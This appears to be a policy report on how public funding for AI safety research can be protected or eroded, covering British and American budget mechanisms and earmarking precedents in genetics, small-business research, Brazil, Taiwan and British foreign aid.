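Parliament does not protect the AI Security Institute's budget line either. Each year it votes on a department's spending totals under a few broad headings. In the memorandum for 2026-27, DSIT (2026) asked for £15.2 billion of capital. Its list of main spending areas includes the Met Office and the Geospatial Commission but not the institute. AI shares a heading, which has £451 million of capital, with broadband and the media regulator Ofcom. Ministers could halve the institute's £60 million and move the other half to broadband without exceeding any total that Parliament had approved.

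Money can also leave a heading altogether. DSIT reports examples of three ordinary methods:

- A budget cover transfer moves money from one department to another. DSIT passed on £19.3 million this way in 2025-26 from its budget for running costs.
- A switch moves money between capital and day-to-day spending. DSIT switched £21.5 million to pay for cloud computing.
- Under a budget exchange, a department gives up money it cannot spend this year and gets it back next year. Part of a £34.3 million increase for broadband came from this.

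These mechanisms are legitimate and can benefit a research institute. A laboratory whose new computers arrive three months late would lose the money for them without budget exchange. But the same flexibility makes it easy to take money from a programme that is slow to spend, as new research programmes often are.

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and split up its work. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that ministers had still not decided where some of the other work would go. The institute probably gained influence by moving closer to the prime minister. But the plan that promised it £60 million a year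 came from the abolished department, and a promise based on one department's priorities may lapse when another takes over.

### A four-year settlement reopened after one year

The spending review was meant to fix capital budgets until 2030, but about a year later the government took at least 1 percent of every department's capital budget to pay for a new defence plan (*Defence Investment Plan largely funded by reallocating departments’ capital budgets*, Civil Service World, 1 July 2026). The October Budget then took another 1 percent for the three years from 2027-28. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, estimates that the two cuts together take around £1 billion from the new business and science department's £62 billion over four years.

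If the AI Security Institute bore a proportional share, it would lose 1 percent of its budget in the first year and 2 percent in each of the next three:

£0.6 million + 3 × £1.2 million = £4.2 million

That is less than 2 percent of its £240 million. The larger danger is that departments choose what to cut. A department that has to save 2 percent overall can spare its biggest programmes and close a small one. Coe writes that the business and science department was still working out the details.

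In practice the institute gained, because the same Budget gave it an additional £120 million. HM Treasury does not say what period this covers. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year, but over ten years it would raise it to only £72 million. Either increase is far larger than the amount a proportional cut would have taken. But the increase came from ministers who currently care about AI risk, and their successors could remove it under the same rules.

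### The national research funder

The strategic AI research budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, rises from £143 million in 2026-27 to £397 million in 2029-30, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). The 2029-30 figure is more than six times the institute's planned £60 million. The government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts UKRI's total spending aimed directly at AI at £1.6 billion over four years, and says the part UKRI delivers for the science department is "subject to change".

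It is hard to find out how much of the £1.6 billion is for safety. The yearly figures in Times Higher Education list AI as one item, with no share reserved for safety research. UKRI does support some safety research, including the Systemic Safety Grants and the Alignment Project. The £1.6 billion also pays for two new laboratories meant to make AI cheaper, more reliable and easier to use (DSIT, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*). The reliability work would count as safety research under a broad definition, like the one behind the call for a third of AI research budgets, but probably not under a narrow one.

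The definition of safety research could easily matter more than any likely budget cut. A 1 percent share of the £1.6 billion would be £16 million. A 15 percent share, roughly the proportion of the US National Science Foundation's AI grants that counts as safety research on a broad definition, would be £240 million, as much as the institute's whole settlement.

In December 2025 Kendall (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a House of Commons committee about the government's research spending. The letter lists up to £500 million for British AI companies, £250 million for computing power and £137 million for the use of AI in science, but no sum for AI safety research. The omission is weak evidence of neglect, because the committee had asked about Britain's own AI capability and not about safety. But it left the committee with no figure for safety research to compare with next year's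 spending.

### What Congress authorises and what it pays

In the United States, a research programme normally needs two decisions from Congress. An *authorisation* creates the programme and often sets a maximum budget. An *appropriation* provides the money, usually for one year, and can be much smaller than the amount authorised. For the 2024 fiscal year, the CHIPS and Science Act authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion (58 percent). If Congress passed one of the three current bills on frontier AI, the new regulator would also need an appropriation.

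The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the American counterpart of Britain's institute. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, compared with about $88 million for Britain's institute in 2025-26.

The words "up to" make the $10 million a ceiling, so an agency that spent $3 million would have complied. Congress also put the figure in the explanatory statement that accompanies the appropriations act, not in the act itself. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the Indian Health Service's decision to close a programme for disabled Native American children. The agency had paid for the programme out of a lump sum, and Congress had discussed it in committee documents but had never required it by law. An agency could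 close a safety programme that appears only in an explanatory statement in the same way, without review by the courts.

NSF had a small programme specifically for AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which awarded its first $10.9 million in 2023. The programme depended partly on money from the philanthropic donor now called Coefficient Giving.

For the 2026 fiscal year, President Trump asked Congress to cut NSF's total budget by 57 percent, to $3.9 billion. In January 2026, Congress instead appropriated $8.75 billion, a cut of about 3 percent. An annual vote can therefore protect research funding from a president who wants to cut it, provided that the president then spends the money.

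### Rescission, impoundment and cancelled grants

*Impoundment* is when a president withholds money that Congress has appropriated. Congress restricted it in 1974, after Richard Nixon withheld billions of dollars. A president who wants to cancel an appropriation must now propose a *rescission* and may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. Unless both houses approve the rescission by then, the government must release the money.

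In July 2025 Congress rescinded about $9 billion, mostly from foreign aid and the rest from public broadcasting. The rescission was legal and needed only a simple majority in each house.

The following month the administration proposed cancelling another $4.9 billion of foreign aid, about a month before the fiscal year ended. The 45 days Congress had to consider the proposal would run past the end of the year, so much of the money would expire before Congress had to decide. Critics call this a pocket rescission. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, considers it illegal. In September the Supreme Court nevertheless let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen while a lawsuit continued. The majority thought the 1974 law probably did not allow aid groups to sue.

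A safety programme with one-year money would be exposed to the same manoeuvre. Suppose Congress appropriates $10 million for AI safety grants and the agency has signed grants worth $4 million by late August. A proposal to rescind the other $6 million could make that money lapse without a vote. An agency that signed all its grants by March would leave nothing to rescind, and a two-year appropriation would make the manoeuvre much harder to time.

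Research agencies have also withheld funding without any formal proposal to cut it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in August 2025 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, had broken the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 by cancelling grants and holding back new ones. GAO can report a violation to Congress or go to court, but it cannot order an agency to release the money.

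Starting in April 2025, NSF cancelled more than 1,500 grants it had already signed because it said they no longer matched its priorities. In June, a federal judge in California ordered NSF and other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. But in August, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in a case about NIH that disputes over cancelled grants probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally cannot make an agency restart a project.

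Compensation is a poor substitute for keeping a project running. If a research group loses its grant and wins its case three years later, its members will have found other jobs, and the AI models they were studying will be long out of date.

### A smaller programme in Canada

Canada's 2024 budget promised C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million over five years for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute. That is about 2 percent of the package, compared with the British institute's 12 percent share of Britain's AI settlement. The Canadian institute's budget is C$10 million a year, or a little over £5 million, which is less than a tenth of the British institute's.

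The five-year promise gives no more legal certainty than a British spending review, since Canada's parliament also votes money year by year. The promise has survived one change of prime minister, in March 2025, and Canada's institute joined the Alignment Project that July. One reason may be that C$10 million a year is too little to attract much attention from people looking for savings. But a small budget also has fewer defenders, and a cut that is small in dollar terms would be enough to eliminate it.

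### When the money stays and its purpose changes

Hidden reallocation can happen in public budgets too, when a government keeps the total and changes what it buys.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, in what DSIT called a "reset". The announcement, reprinted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, said the institute would get a criminal misuse team and work more closely with the national security agencies. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Many people in AI safety worried that research on keeping AI under human control would be dropped next.

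Most of the spending since the institute changed its name suggests that the government did not want to leave alignment research. The institute launched the Alignment Project five months after the change, with the explicit aim of making AI systems behave as their designers intend and a budget almost four times that of the first Systemic Safety Grants. The later settlement was meant to keep existing work going.

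But some money probably did move between subjects. The budget was due to fall from £66 million to £60 million, so a new team on criminal misuse had to compete with existing work for staff. The institute also dropped bias from its research agenda. Outsiders can't tell how much money moved without a breakdown of the institute's spending by subject before and after February 2025. Most likely, the change narrowed the institute's work slightly and left alignment research at least as well funded as before.

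The 2026 Budget creates a newer version of the same risk. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) describes a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. Besides the institute's £120 million, it includes £40 million for a unit that will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £60 million for AI cyber defences. Both are sensible purchases, but they mainly fund operations rather than research. A future government could move £20 million from the institute to the response unit and truthfully report that its spending on AI safety had not changed.

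UKRI faces a similar shift on a larger scale. The government wants it to put £1 billion into "big bets" in favoured industrial clusters, and Coe expects UKRI to relabel and adjust some of its existing programmes to fit. Even if UKRI's total budget doesn't fall, a safety researcher could lose out if their university is outside those clusters, or if nobody can explain how the project helps one of the favoured industries.

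In the United States, researchers who had not broken their grant agreements lost funding quickly when NSF changed its mind about which subjects deserved support. The grants it ended in 2025 included research on misinformation, a risk that the British government had offered to fund research on as part of systemic AI safety less than a year earlier.

A better name would not have protected them. Britain's name is worse, but it has not yet done much harm. A written definition of what the money is for would help more. If a settlement required at least £30 million a year to go to research on controlling advanced AI systems, and the institute published its grants and staff by subject, a shift towards policing or cyber defence would be visible within a year.

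### What it takes to undo each protection

The ordinary protections for public research money differ mainly in who must agree to remove them. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Protection | What it takes to undo it | How it has held |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to the legislature | Nothing, since the cut can come first and the report later | DSIT's allocations could change during the year |
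| Named line in a department's plan | A minister's decision | DSIT called its own figures "a guide" |
| Multi-year settlement | A decision by the Treasury and the cabinet | The government cut Britain's 2025 settlement twice within 17 months |
| Signed grant | A letter of termination, and often a court case | NSF ended more than 1,500, and a court restored some |
| Amount written into an appropriations act | A new act, or withholding that survives in court | The Supreme Court let foreign aid stay frozen |

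The top three rows give little protection against a government that has changed its mind, but they still help against neglect. An official looking for an easy saving will usually cut an unnamed programme before one that a committee asks about every year.

The order of the last two is debatable. An appropriations act is harder to repeal than a grant is to cancel, but it protects a total rather than a particular project. An agency that cancels every grant in a field may still have the money to spend on something else. A signed grant protects specific people for a few years, and nobody can take back what they have already spent.

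A funder who fears a change of government can therefore sign grants early and for longer periods. If Britain had signed the full £8.5 million of Systemic Safety Grants in February 2025, stopping the second half would have meant breaking contracts with universities. But signing early leaves the funder less money for better ideas that come up later, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI. A three-year grant with a review by outside researchers after 18 months would be a reasonable compromise, if the funder can end it for poor work but not because ministers have new priorities.

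Reporting would also be more useful if it came before the cut. American appropriations acts already require agencies such as NSF to notify the relevant committees 15 days before moving more than a modest sum between programmes. The notice period is short and doesn't prevent the transfer, but it gives researchers and sympathetic legislators a chance to object before the money moves.

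## Percentages written into statutes and constitutions

A legislature that reserves a percentage by law does not have to renew the commitment every year, and the amount grows with the total it is calculated from. No country appears to have done this for AI safety research, but legislatures have done it for genetics, small-business research, science, education and foreign aid. One of these shares has lasted more than thirty years, while British ministers abandoned another without changing the law.

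### What exists for AI

The most specific proposal is the AI Futures Project's, which would legally require companies to devote at least 25 percent of their compute to safety research. None of the three leading bills in Congress includes this requirement. Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to devote a third of their AI research budgets to safety, but they did not draft a law.

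Congress has enacted little legislation on AI. In August 2026 a selective tracker of federal bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law, which deals with sexual images published without consent. A bill from December 2025 would ask the National Academy of Sciences to write principles for AI research and to propose a grant programme and its budget, according to congress.wiki (2025), a site that summarises legislation.

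One bill, introduced in March 2026, does set a percentage. It would reserve for historically Black colleges and universities at least 10 percent of the funding for the National AI Research Institutes (congress.wiki, 2026). Because this share depends on who does the research rather than on its subject, it is much easier to check than a share for safety research.

### Five percent of the genome budget

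The closest precedent comes from genetics, where a technology's own research budget pays for the study of its risks. In October 1988 James Watson, the first head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the project's money would go to studying its effects on society, a subject that became known as ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications). People worried that employers and insurers would turn away anyone with unfavourable genes, and they remembered that American states had forcibly sterilised people in the name of eugenics.

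*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the NIH genome centre first gave ELSI research 3 percent of its budget and raised this to 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, its partner in the Human Genome Project, gave 3 percent after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989.

In 1993 Congress wrote the NIH share into law. The U.S. Code requires the director of what is now the National Human Genome Research Institute to make "not less than 5 percent" of the institute's appropriation available for proposals on ethical and legal issues. The director can waive the minimum for a year by certifying to a committee in each house of Congress that too few proposals on ethical issues met the review requirements. Because the waiver depends on the supply of good research rather than the state of the budget,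 a director cannot honestly use it just to free up money for sequencing.

Dolan and colleagues give these figures for recent years:

| Year | Institute's budget for outside research | ELSI research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $391 million | $21 million | 5.4% |
| 2019 | $405 million | $21 million | 5.2% |
| 2020 | $430 million | $22 million | 5.1% |
| 2021 | $437 million | $23 million | 5.3% |

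The share stayed just above the minimum, which suggests that the institute treats the minimum as its target. The amount still rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020 because the institute grew.

But the institute applies the 5 percent to a narrower base than the law's wording suggests. It counts only the money it gives to outside researchers, while the statute refers to the amounts appropriated for the institute's purposes. In 2020 Congress appropriated about $606 million for the whole institute. Five percent of that would have been $30 million, but ELSI research received about $22 million, or 3.6 percent. Whether the institute owed the other $8 million depends on which of its spending counts as serving the purposes in the statute.

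The NIH programme continues, while the Department of Energy, which the 1993 law did not cover, eventually closed its own ELSI programme. This is weak evidence that the law made the difference, because the department also turned away from human genetics after the genome project ended. NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposed in May to keep offering grants of up to five years, with only minor changes, when NIH had been cancelling grants in other subjects. The percentage does not protect the programme from a cut to the whole institute, because the minimum would halve if Congress halved the base.

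The US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in 2025. Five percent of that would be $165 million, more than 16 times the funding ceiling Congress set for the US AI safety institute in 2024.

### What the genome money bought

By September 1991 the NIH programme had paid for 25 research grants and ten national conferences. In 2020, 68 percent of its money went to projects researchers proposed themselves, and the rest to work the institute initiated. About $4 million of the total went to training. According to Dolan and colleagues, there was almost no literature on the social effects of new technologies before the programme, which has since supported thousands of articles and books. The support for training may be the most encouraging part of the precedent for AI safety, which is short of experienced supervisors, because a university can plan a training programme around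 money it expects every year.

The programme was less successful at staying independent. In its early years a working group of outside experts guided it, set up task forces and drafted policy options. In 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest at interference in its budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits. After an outside review recommended moving policy work to a committee higher in government, the remaining members resigned too. Later advisory groups focused on planning the research and reviewing grants.

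The dispute did not threaten the 5 percent, because the law protects the amount and leaves the director in charge of the money. Andrews later quoted Watson as saying he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews was a critic of the programme and Watson may have been joking, but the arrangement would have allowed him to create such a group.

People who study the programme still disagree about whether it influenced policy. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. They also link it to the Supreme Court's ruling that a company could not patent naturally occurring human genes. The research informed a federal advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence in the case.

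These links are plausible, but it is hard to tell what Congress and the court would have done without the research. Two of the three authors also work at a centre that the ELSI programme funds. In 2005 the institute's advisers concluded that a grant programme inside the government had no legal power to present policy recommendations to the country or Congress. The programme paid for research that officials could use, but nobody had to act on it. A law that reserved the same share for AI safety research could have just as little effect on which models companies release, unless it also required someone to respond to the findings.

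Other countries settled on similar figures. The Dutch government earmarked 4 percent of a €189 million genomics programme in 2001, and some Norwegian programmes allocate 2 to 5 percent. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposes a 5 percent share for research on deliberately altering the climate, but calls for the ethics research to be independent. It cites the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued that placing ELSI research inside the genome project ruled out truly independent criticism.

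Full separation would be harder for AI safety because many safety researchers need access to unreleased models, whereas an ethicist can study genetic discrimination without access to a sequencing laboratory. As one compromise, an outside body could control the money while the researchers it pays work inside the company.

### How American agencies miscounted the base

Since 1982, US agencies have had to reserve part of their research money for small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. It applies to any agency that spends at least $100 million a year on research outside its own laboratories. The share was 2.5 percent until 2011 and is now 3.2 percent. Agencies that spend more than $1 billion must reserve another 0.45 percent for a smaller sister programme. The two programmes together awarded about $5.1 billion in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the Congressional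 Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

Under the law, the base is the money an agency legally commits to research in a year, minus the portion for research by its own employees in government facilities. Outsiders can't find this figure in an appropriations act. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) explains that this is because the money for outside research may come from several accounts that also pay for other things. The agency doesn't know the final figure until the year is over.

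Suppose an agency expects to commit $1 billion to outside research and reserves 3.2 percent, or $32 million. Late in the year it signs an extra $100 million of contracts. It must now reserve $35.2 million, so it is $3.2 million short and has little time to find good proposals.

Leaving something out of the base is a much easier way to pay less. If the agency decides that a $200 million programme does not count as research, the minimum it must spend falls from $32 million to $25.6 million, and it still reports 3.2 percent.

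GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2013) reported that some agencies had improperly excluded spending from the base and that they used different methods of calculation. The table adds findings from GAO's later audits with the same title (2015, 2016, 2017).

| Fiscal year | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| 2006 to 2011 | 8 of 11 agencies did not consistently spend the required share |
| 2013 | 9 of 11 appeared to comply, but most had reported planned budgets, not actual commitments |
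| 2014 | 9 of 11 appeared to comply, but 6 did not fully list or explain what they had left out of the base |
| 2015 | 8 of the 9 agencies with proper data complied; nobody could check the other two |

Compliance seems to have improved after Congress ordered regular audits in 2011, though complying for one year is easier than complying for six in a row. In 2015, nobody could check compliance at the Environmental Protection Agency or the Department of Defense. The environmental agency later fixed its reporting. Defense was still reporting appropriations rather than commitments in the programme's 2018 report, according to SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy. In 2019, the department asked Congress to change the calculation method instead.

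Some errors increased the amount an agency was required to spend. GAO's *Federal Research* describes a 1997 audit that found more than $100 million of costs wrongly included in the National Science Foundation's base. At the 2.5 percent rate, that would have raised the foundation's minimum by about $2.5 million, so some of the miscounting was probably due to confusion rather than evasion. In 2014 the Department of Agriculture spent enough on outside research to be required to fund the sister programme, but it had never set one up, partly because the official guidance did not explain when an agency had to start.

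The law relies more on reports than on penalties. The Small Business Administration collects the agencies' figures and sends them to Congress, but its reports for 2009 to 2011 arrived two to four years late. In AI, a report that late would describe how companies had divided compute for models they had since retired.

Congress could avoid much of this by using a base that anyone can look up. The auditors considered using an agency's total research budget, which some officials thought would be easier to administer. The same percentage of this larger base would take more money from the agency's own laboratories and other outside researchers, but a lower percentage could keep the amount the same.

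The programme also had an expiry date, and its authority lapsed on 30 September 2025 while Congress was debating changes to it. Companies with existing awards kept their money, but agencies stopped inviting proposals and making new awards. President Trump signed a renewal on 13 April 2026, which runs until September 2031. The 3.2 percent requirement and the agencies' duty to calculate it properly did not keep new awards going during the lapse. A set-aside for AI safety would be more secure if it continued until Congress voted to end it.

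### São Paulo's 1 percent

Silva recounts that in 1947 scientists and engineers in the Brazilian state of São Paulo proposed a research foundation that would receive at least 0.5 percent of the state's ordinary revenue. The state wrote the share into its constitution that year. The foundation, FAPESP, did not begin work until 1962, so the money had no recipient for fifteen years.

In 1989 a new state constitution raised the share to 1 percent of tax revenue. Adusp (2024), an association of University of São Paulo teachers, notes that the base excludes the taxes that the state passes on to its municipalities. Municipalities receive a quarter of the state's main sales tax, so R$100 of that tax gives FAPESP 75 centavos.

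Article 271 of the constitution also puts the income under the foundation's exclusive administration and requires the state to pay it every month, based on the previous month's tax receipts. The foundation could calculate each payment for itself, so it could tell if a governor withheld money.

FAPESP had a budget of R$2.8 billion in 2024, which was 57 percent of the resources of all Brazil's state research foundations, according to the foundation's magazine, Pesquisa FAPESP (2026). The average state foundation received 0.51 percent of its state's tax revenue. A former chairman told the magazine that the secure income had let FAPESP pay for larger and longer projects. São Paulo is Brazil's richest state, so FAPESP's 1 percent share of tax revenue does not explain the whole difference. The magazine also has an interest in defending the foundation's funding.

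In 2024 the state government found a possible way around the state constitution. A temporary clause in Brazil's federal constitution lets states use 30 percent of certain earmarked revenues for other purposes. Health and education funding is exempt, but research funding is not. The state's draft budget guidelines for 2025 applied the clause to FAPESP. A proposed amendment to the draft, recorded by the state legislature (Alesp, 2024), put the loss at R$600 million. If that was 30 percent of FAPESP's constitutional share, the full share was worth about R$2 billion, and the rest of its budget probably came from other income.

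Several legislators objected. According to another amendment in the Alesp records, the federal clause did not apply because FAPESP receives a transfer from the state, not tax revenue of its own. Governments should release reserved money only in extreme need, not at their own discretion, according to a further proposal published by Alesp.

The state constitution specified how much the state owed and when, but a state constitution cannot override a federal one. A national law on AI safety funding would face a similar problem if a later law let ministers release a fraction of all reserved money for other uses. The AI law would need an exemption, and its supporters would have to notice the list of exemptions in time to get it added.

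### Brazil's federal science fund

Brazil's national science fund, the FNDCT, also had dedicated income, but the federal government kept much of it from researchers. According to Ipea, the government's economic research institute, when the government wanted to improve its finances, it blocked part of the fund's spending or placed the money in a contingency reserve. The fund could not carry unspent money into the next year, and that money improved the government's budget balance.

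Congress passed a law to end the practice. President Jair Bolsonaro signed it in January 2021 but vetoed its ban on contingency reserves and a provision releasing money held back in 2020. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, put the amounts at stake at R$4.8 billion for 2021 and R$4.2 billion for 2020. More than 90 scientific and academic organisations campaigned against the vetoes, and in March Congress restored the ban on reserves.

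The law also exempts science and innovation spending from the limits a government can impose during the year, if the money comes from a fund created for that purpose. Juruá Docs' *Lei Complementar 177, de 12/01/2021 (D.O. 13/01/2021)* (2021) reproduces this clause. A legal note for the university teachers' union ANDES (2021) interprets it as forbidding limits on both committing and paying out the money.

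Bolsonaro tried again in August 2022 with a provisional decree that capped the fund's spending for several years. The Supreme Court suspended the decree that November, enforcing a specific prohibition that dated from 2021. Before 2021, the fund's supporters could only complain that the government was ignoring the purpose of the money.

São Paulo's arrangement was stronger from the start because the money left the treasury every month. A percentage of revenue is worth little to researchers if the government may put it in an account set aside for them and then refuse to let them spend it.

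### Taiwan's suspended minimum

Taiwan had the largest of these shares. Article 164 of its 1947 constitution required the central government to spend at least 15 percent of its total budget on education, science and culture. The minimum was 25 percent for provinces and 35 percent for cities and counties. Here too, people argued about the base, including whether the "total budget" covered the special budgets that governments pass separately for large projects.

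In 1997 Taiwan's National Assembly, which then had the power to amend the constitution, suspended the minimums. The Ministry of Education's *Articles of the Constitution of the Republic of China Pertaining to Education* quotes the amendment, which gives priority to funding for education, science and culture, "the restrictions in Article 164 of the Constitution notwithstanding". Article 164 is still in the constitution but is no longer binding.

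In *J. Y. Interpretation No.463*, Taiwan's Constitutional Court held that, after the change, legislators would decide the amounts and percentages and would answer to voters for their choices. It therefore did not need to settle what "total budget" had meant. A government could satisfy a duty to give "priority" with almost any budget, since the word does not specify an amount.

Changing this minimum required a three-quarters vote in the Assembly, a larger majority than most of the other protections here require. But the minimum committed a large part of every government's budget, so every level of government had something to gain from removing it.

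In 2000 the legislature created a weaker replacement, an ordinary law requiring all levels of government together to spend at least 21.5 percent of their average revenue over the previous three years on education. Amendments have since raised this to 23 percent. The three-year average keeps one year of low revenue from causing a sudden cut. But the new minimum covers only education, so science and culture no longer have one.

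Education spending did not collapse. Taiwan's Ministry of Education reports that it reached NT$772.58 billion in 2010, or 5.67 percent of GDP, about a quarter of it in the private sector. Most voters there care about schools, so education may not have needed constitutional protection. Research on the control of AI has the support of far fewer voters, and its position would be closer to that of science, which lost its guarantee.

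### Britain's aid target

The UK's *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* requires a minister to ensure that foreign aid amounts to 0.7 percent of gross national income every year. Britain first reached that figure in 2013, and all three main parties supported it.

If the government's annual report shows a lower figure, the minister must explain why in a statement to Parliament and describe any steps taken to meet the target the following year. The Act lists the explanations the minister may give:

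- economic circumstances, especially a large change in national income
- fiscal circumstances, such as the effect on taxes, public spending and borrowing
- circumstances outside the United Kingdom

Under section 3, the statement is "the only means of securing accountability", and missing the target does not affect the lawfulness of anything anyone does. No charity, foreign government or taxpayer can ask a court to order the spending.

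*Breaching the 0.7% international aid target* (Fox, 2025) describes how little attention these clauses received. A parliamentary committee had warned in 2010 that a nearly identical draft would give the government "an easy excuse for not meeting the target". When the later bill reached committee in the House of Commons, MPs dealt with both accountability clauses in five minutes.

Ministers first used the excuse in November 2020, when they announced a cut in aid to 0.5 percent because of the cost of the pandemic. They planned to change the law, then decided they did not have to. In July 2021 Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, said aid would return to 0.7 percent once official forecasts showed that the government was not borrowing for day-to-day spending and that underlying debt was falling. MPs approved this by 35 votes. HM Treasury (2021) promised that these two tests would no longer apply after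 one year back at 0.7 percent.

Aid has not yet returned to 0.7 percent. Ministers cited fiscal circumstances when they explained the 2021 shortfall to the UK Parliament, and again in the statement on 2022. In 2025 the government announced a further cut, to 0.3 percent by 2027, to pay for defence. That July, the UK Parliament's *0.7 per cent of GNI on ODA target 2024* (2025) recorded ministers' admission that, on the latest forecast, Britain would not meet the tests before the next election.

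Lawyers disagreed about whether a government could plan to miss the target. Lord Garnier, a former solicitor general, argued that ministers had to aim for 0.7 percent until Parliament changed the law. The government said it was entitled to depart from the figure in exceptional circumstances. The answer made little practical difference, because Section 3 barred the courts from intervening.

The Act still forced ministers to admit each miss in public, and it gave their opponents a number to use against them. But this pressure was evidently not enough to make ministers find the money in 2021, when British aid was £11.4 billion, about £4.5 billion less than 0.7 percent would have required.

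A safety minimum with a similar exception for "competitive circumstances" would be nearly useless. An AI company can always cite a rival, and would probably do so in the years when capability research was moving fastest. The genome law's exception is a better model because it depends on whether good proposals exist, rather than on whether the money would be useful elsewhere.

### Refugee costs inside the aid total

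Britain's aid figure includes some money spent within Britain. Donor countries have agreed that a government may count the cost of supporting refugees and asylum seekers at home for their first twelve months. The cost was minor in Britain until people began arriving from Afghanistan and Ukraine and the government put large numbers of asylum seekers in hotels.

The British government's aid statistics show the effect. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

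| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total aid | £11.4 billion | £12.8 billion | £15.3 billion |
| Refugee costs in Britain | £1.1 billion | £3.7 billion | £4.3 billion |
| Total as a share of national income | 0.50% | 0.51% | 0.58% |
| All other aid | £10.4 billion | £9.1 billion | £11.0 billion |
| All other aid as a share of national income | 0.45% | 0.36% | 0.42% |

Between 2021 and 2022 the reported aid share rose slightly, while the share left after refugee costs fell by a fifth. The government had come to treat 0.5 percent as a limit as well as a goal, so spending more on hotels for refugees left less for other aid. In 2022 the Foreign Office paused aid spending it considered non-essential. The Treasury later added £2.5 billion over two years. This is one reason the 2023 figures look better, but it did not cover the full increase in refugee costs.

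Housing refugees is a humanitarian purpose, and international rules allowed the government to count it as aid. But the department that paid for the hotels could charge much of the bill to the aid budget, so it had less reason to control the cost. The 2015 Act did not protect against this, because its test applies only to the total in the annual report.

An AI company could produce the same pattern by counting the rising cost of its misuse monitors towards a minimum for safety research. Parliament could have prevented this in the aid budget by excluding domestic costs from the 0.7 percent or capping their share of it. A research minimum needs a similar exclusion before the expensive category appears, because afterwards the people who benefit from it will resist the change.

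### How hard each lock was to open

| Reserved money | What it takes to escape | Who can enforce it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US genome ethics research, 5% | A certificate that too few proposals passed review, or a new act | Mainly Congress | Above 5% in 2018 to 2021, on the institute's narrower base |
| US small-business research, 3.2% | A generous definition of the base, or letting the programme expire | Auditors, who can only report | Frequent shortfalls, then a six-month stop |
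| São Paulo research, 1% | A three-fifths vote to amend the state constitution, or the federal 30% clause | The foundation, through the courts | R$2.8 billion budget in 2024, and a proposed cut for 2025 |
| Brazil's federal science fund | Before 2021, an ordinary budget decision; now, a new law | The courts | A decree to cap it failed in 2022 |
| Taiwan's education, science and culture, 15% | A three-quarters vote of the National Assembly | The Constitutional Court | Suspended in 1997 |
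| British foreign aid, 0.7% | A ministerial statement | Parliament, through political pressure | Missed every year since 2021 |

A protection's legal rank is a poor guide to how long it lasts. Taiwan's constitutional minimum was formally much harder to remove than the American genome law, which Congress could repeal with an ordinary vote, but only the genome law has survived. The amount of money protected seems a likely explanation. A government that needed money could free up a great deal by removing a minimum of 15 percent of its budget, while repealing the genome law would have freed only $22 million in 2020.

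The larger AI proposals would give lobbyists a strong reason to spend heavily on weakening them. A quarter of Anthropic's compute, for example, would be worth about $10 billion a year. A 5 percent share of public AI research spending would be a less attractive target and so might last longer, but it would not affect compute inside companies.

The other large difference is whether somebody with a direct interest can demand the money. São Paulo's foundation knows what it is owed each month and has the staff and legal standing to fight for it. The people who lost British aid were mostly abroad and had no claim they could take to court. American small companies could lobby Congress, but few could work out whether an agency had calculated its base correctly.

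An AI safety law could name an independent research body and give it the right to sue for a share of a published total, making it a claimant like FAPESP. The body could check a share of money against the government's accounts. If the share were of compute, the law would also have to give the body access to an audited count of chip-hours, because a right to a quarter of an unknown number would be almost impossible to enforce.

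## Levies, trust funds and treaty funds

A research body with a legal right to its money may still have to press a finance ministry to release it. A *levy* can bypass the annual budget. It is a compulsory charge on an industry, and the law reserves the proceeds for a stated purpose. The money usually goes into a *trust fund*, a separate account that receives dedicated income and may pay out only for stated purposes.

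In the United States, fuel suppliers pay a federal tax of 18.4 cents on each gallon of petrol and pass the cost on to drivers. Nearly all of the money goes into the Highway Trust Fund. Congress authorises spending from the fund for several years at a time, and the law directs 2.86 cents of each 18.4 to public transport and most of the rest to roads. Anyone designing a similar fund for AI safety research would also have to decide who pays, which account receives the money, who can release it and how they must divide it.

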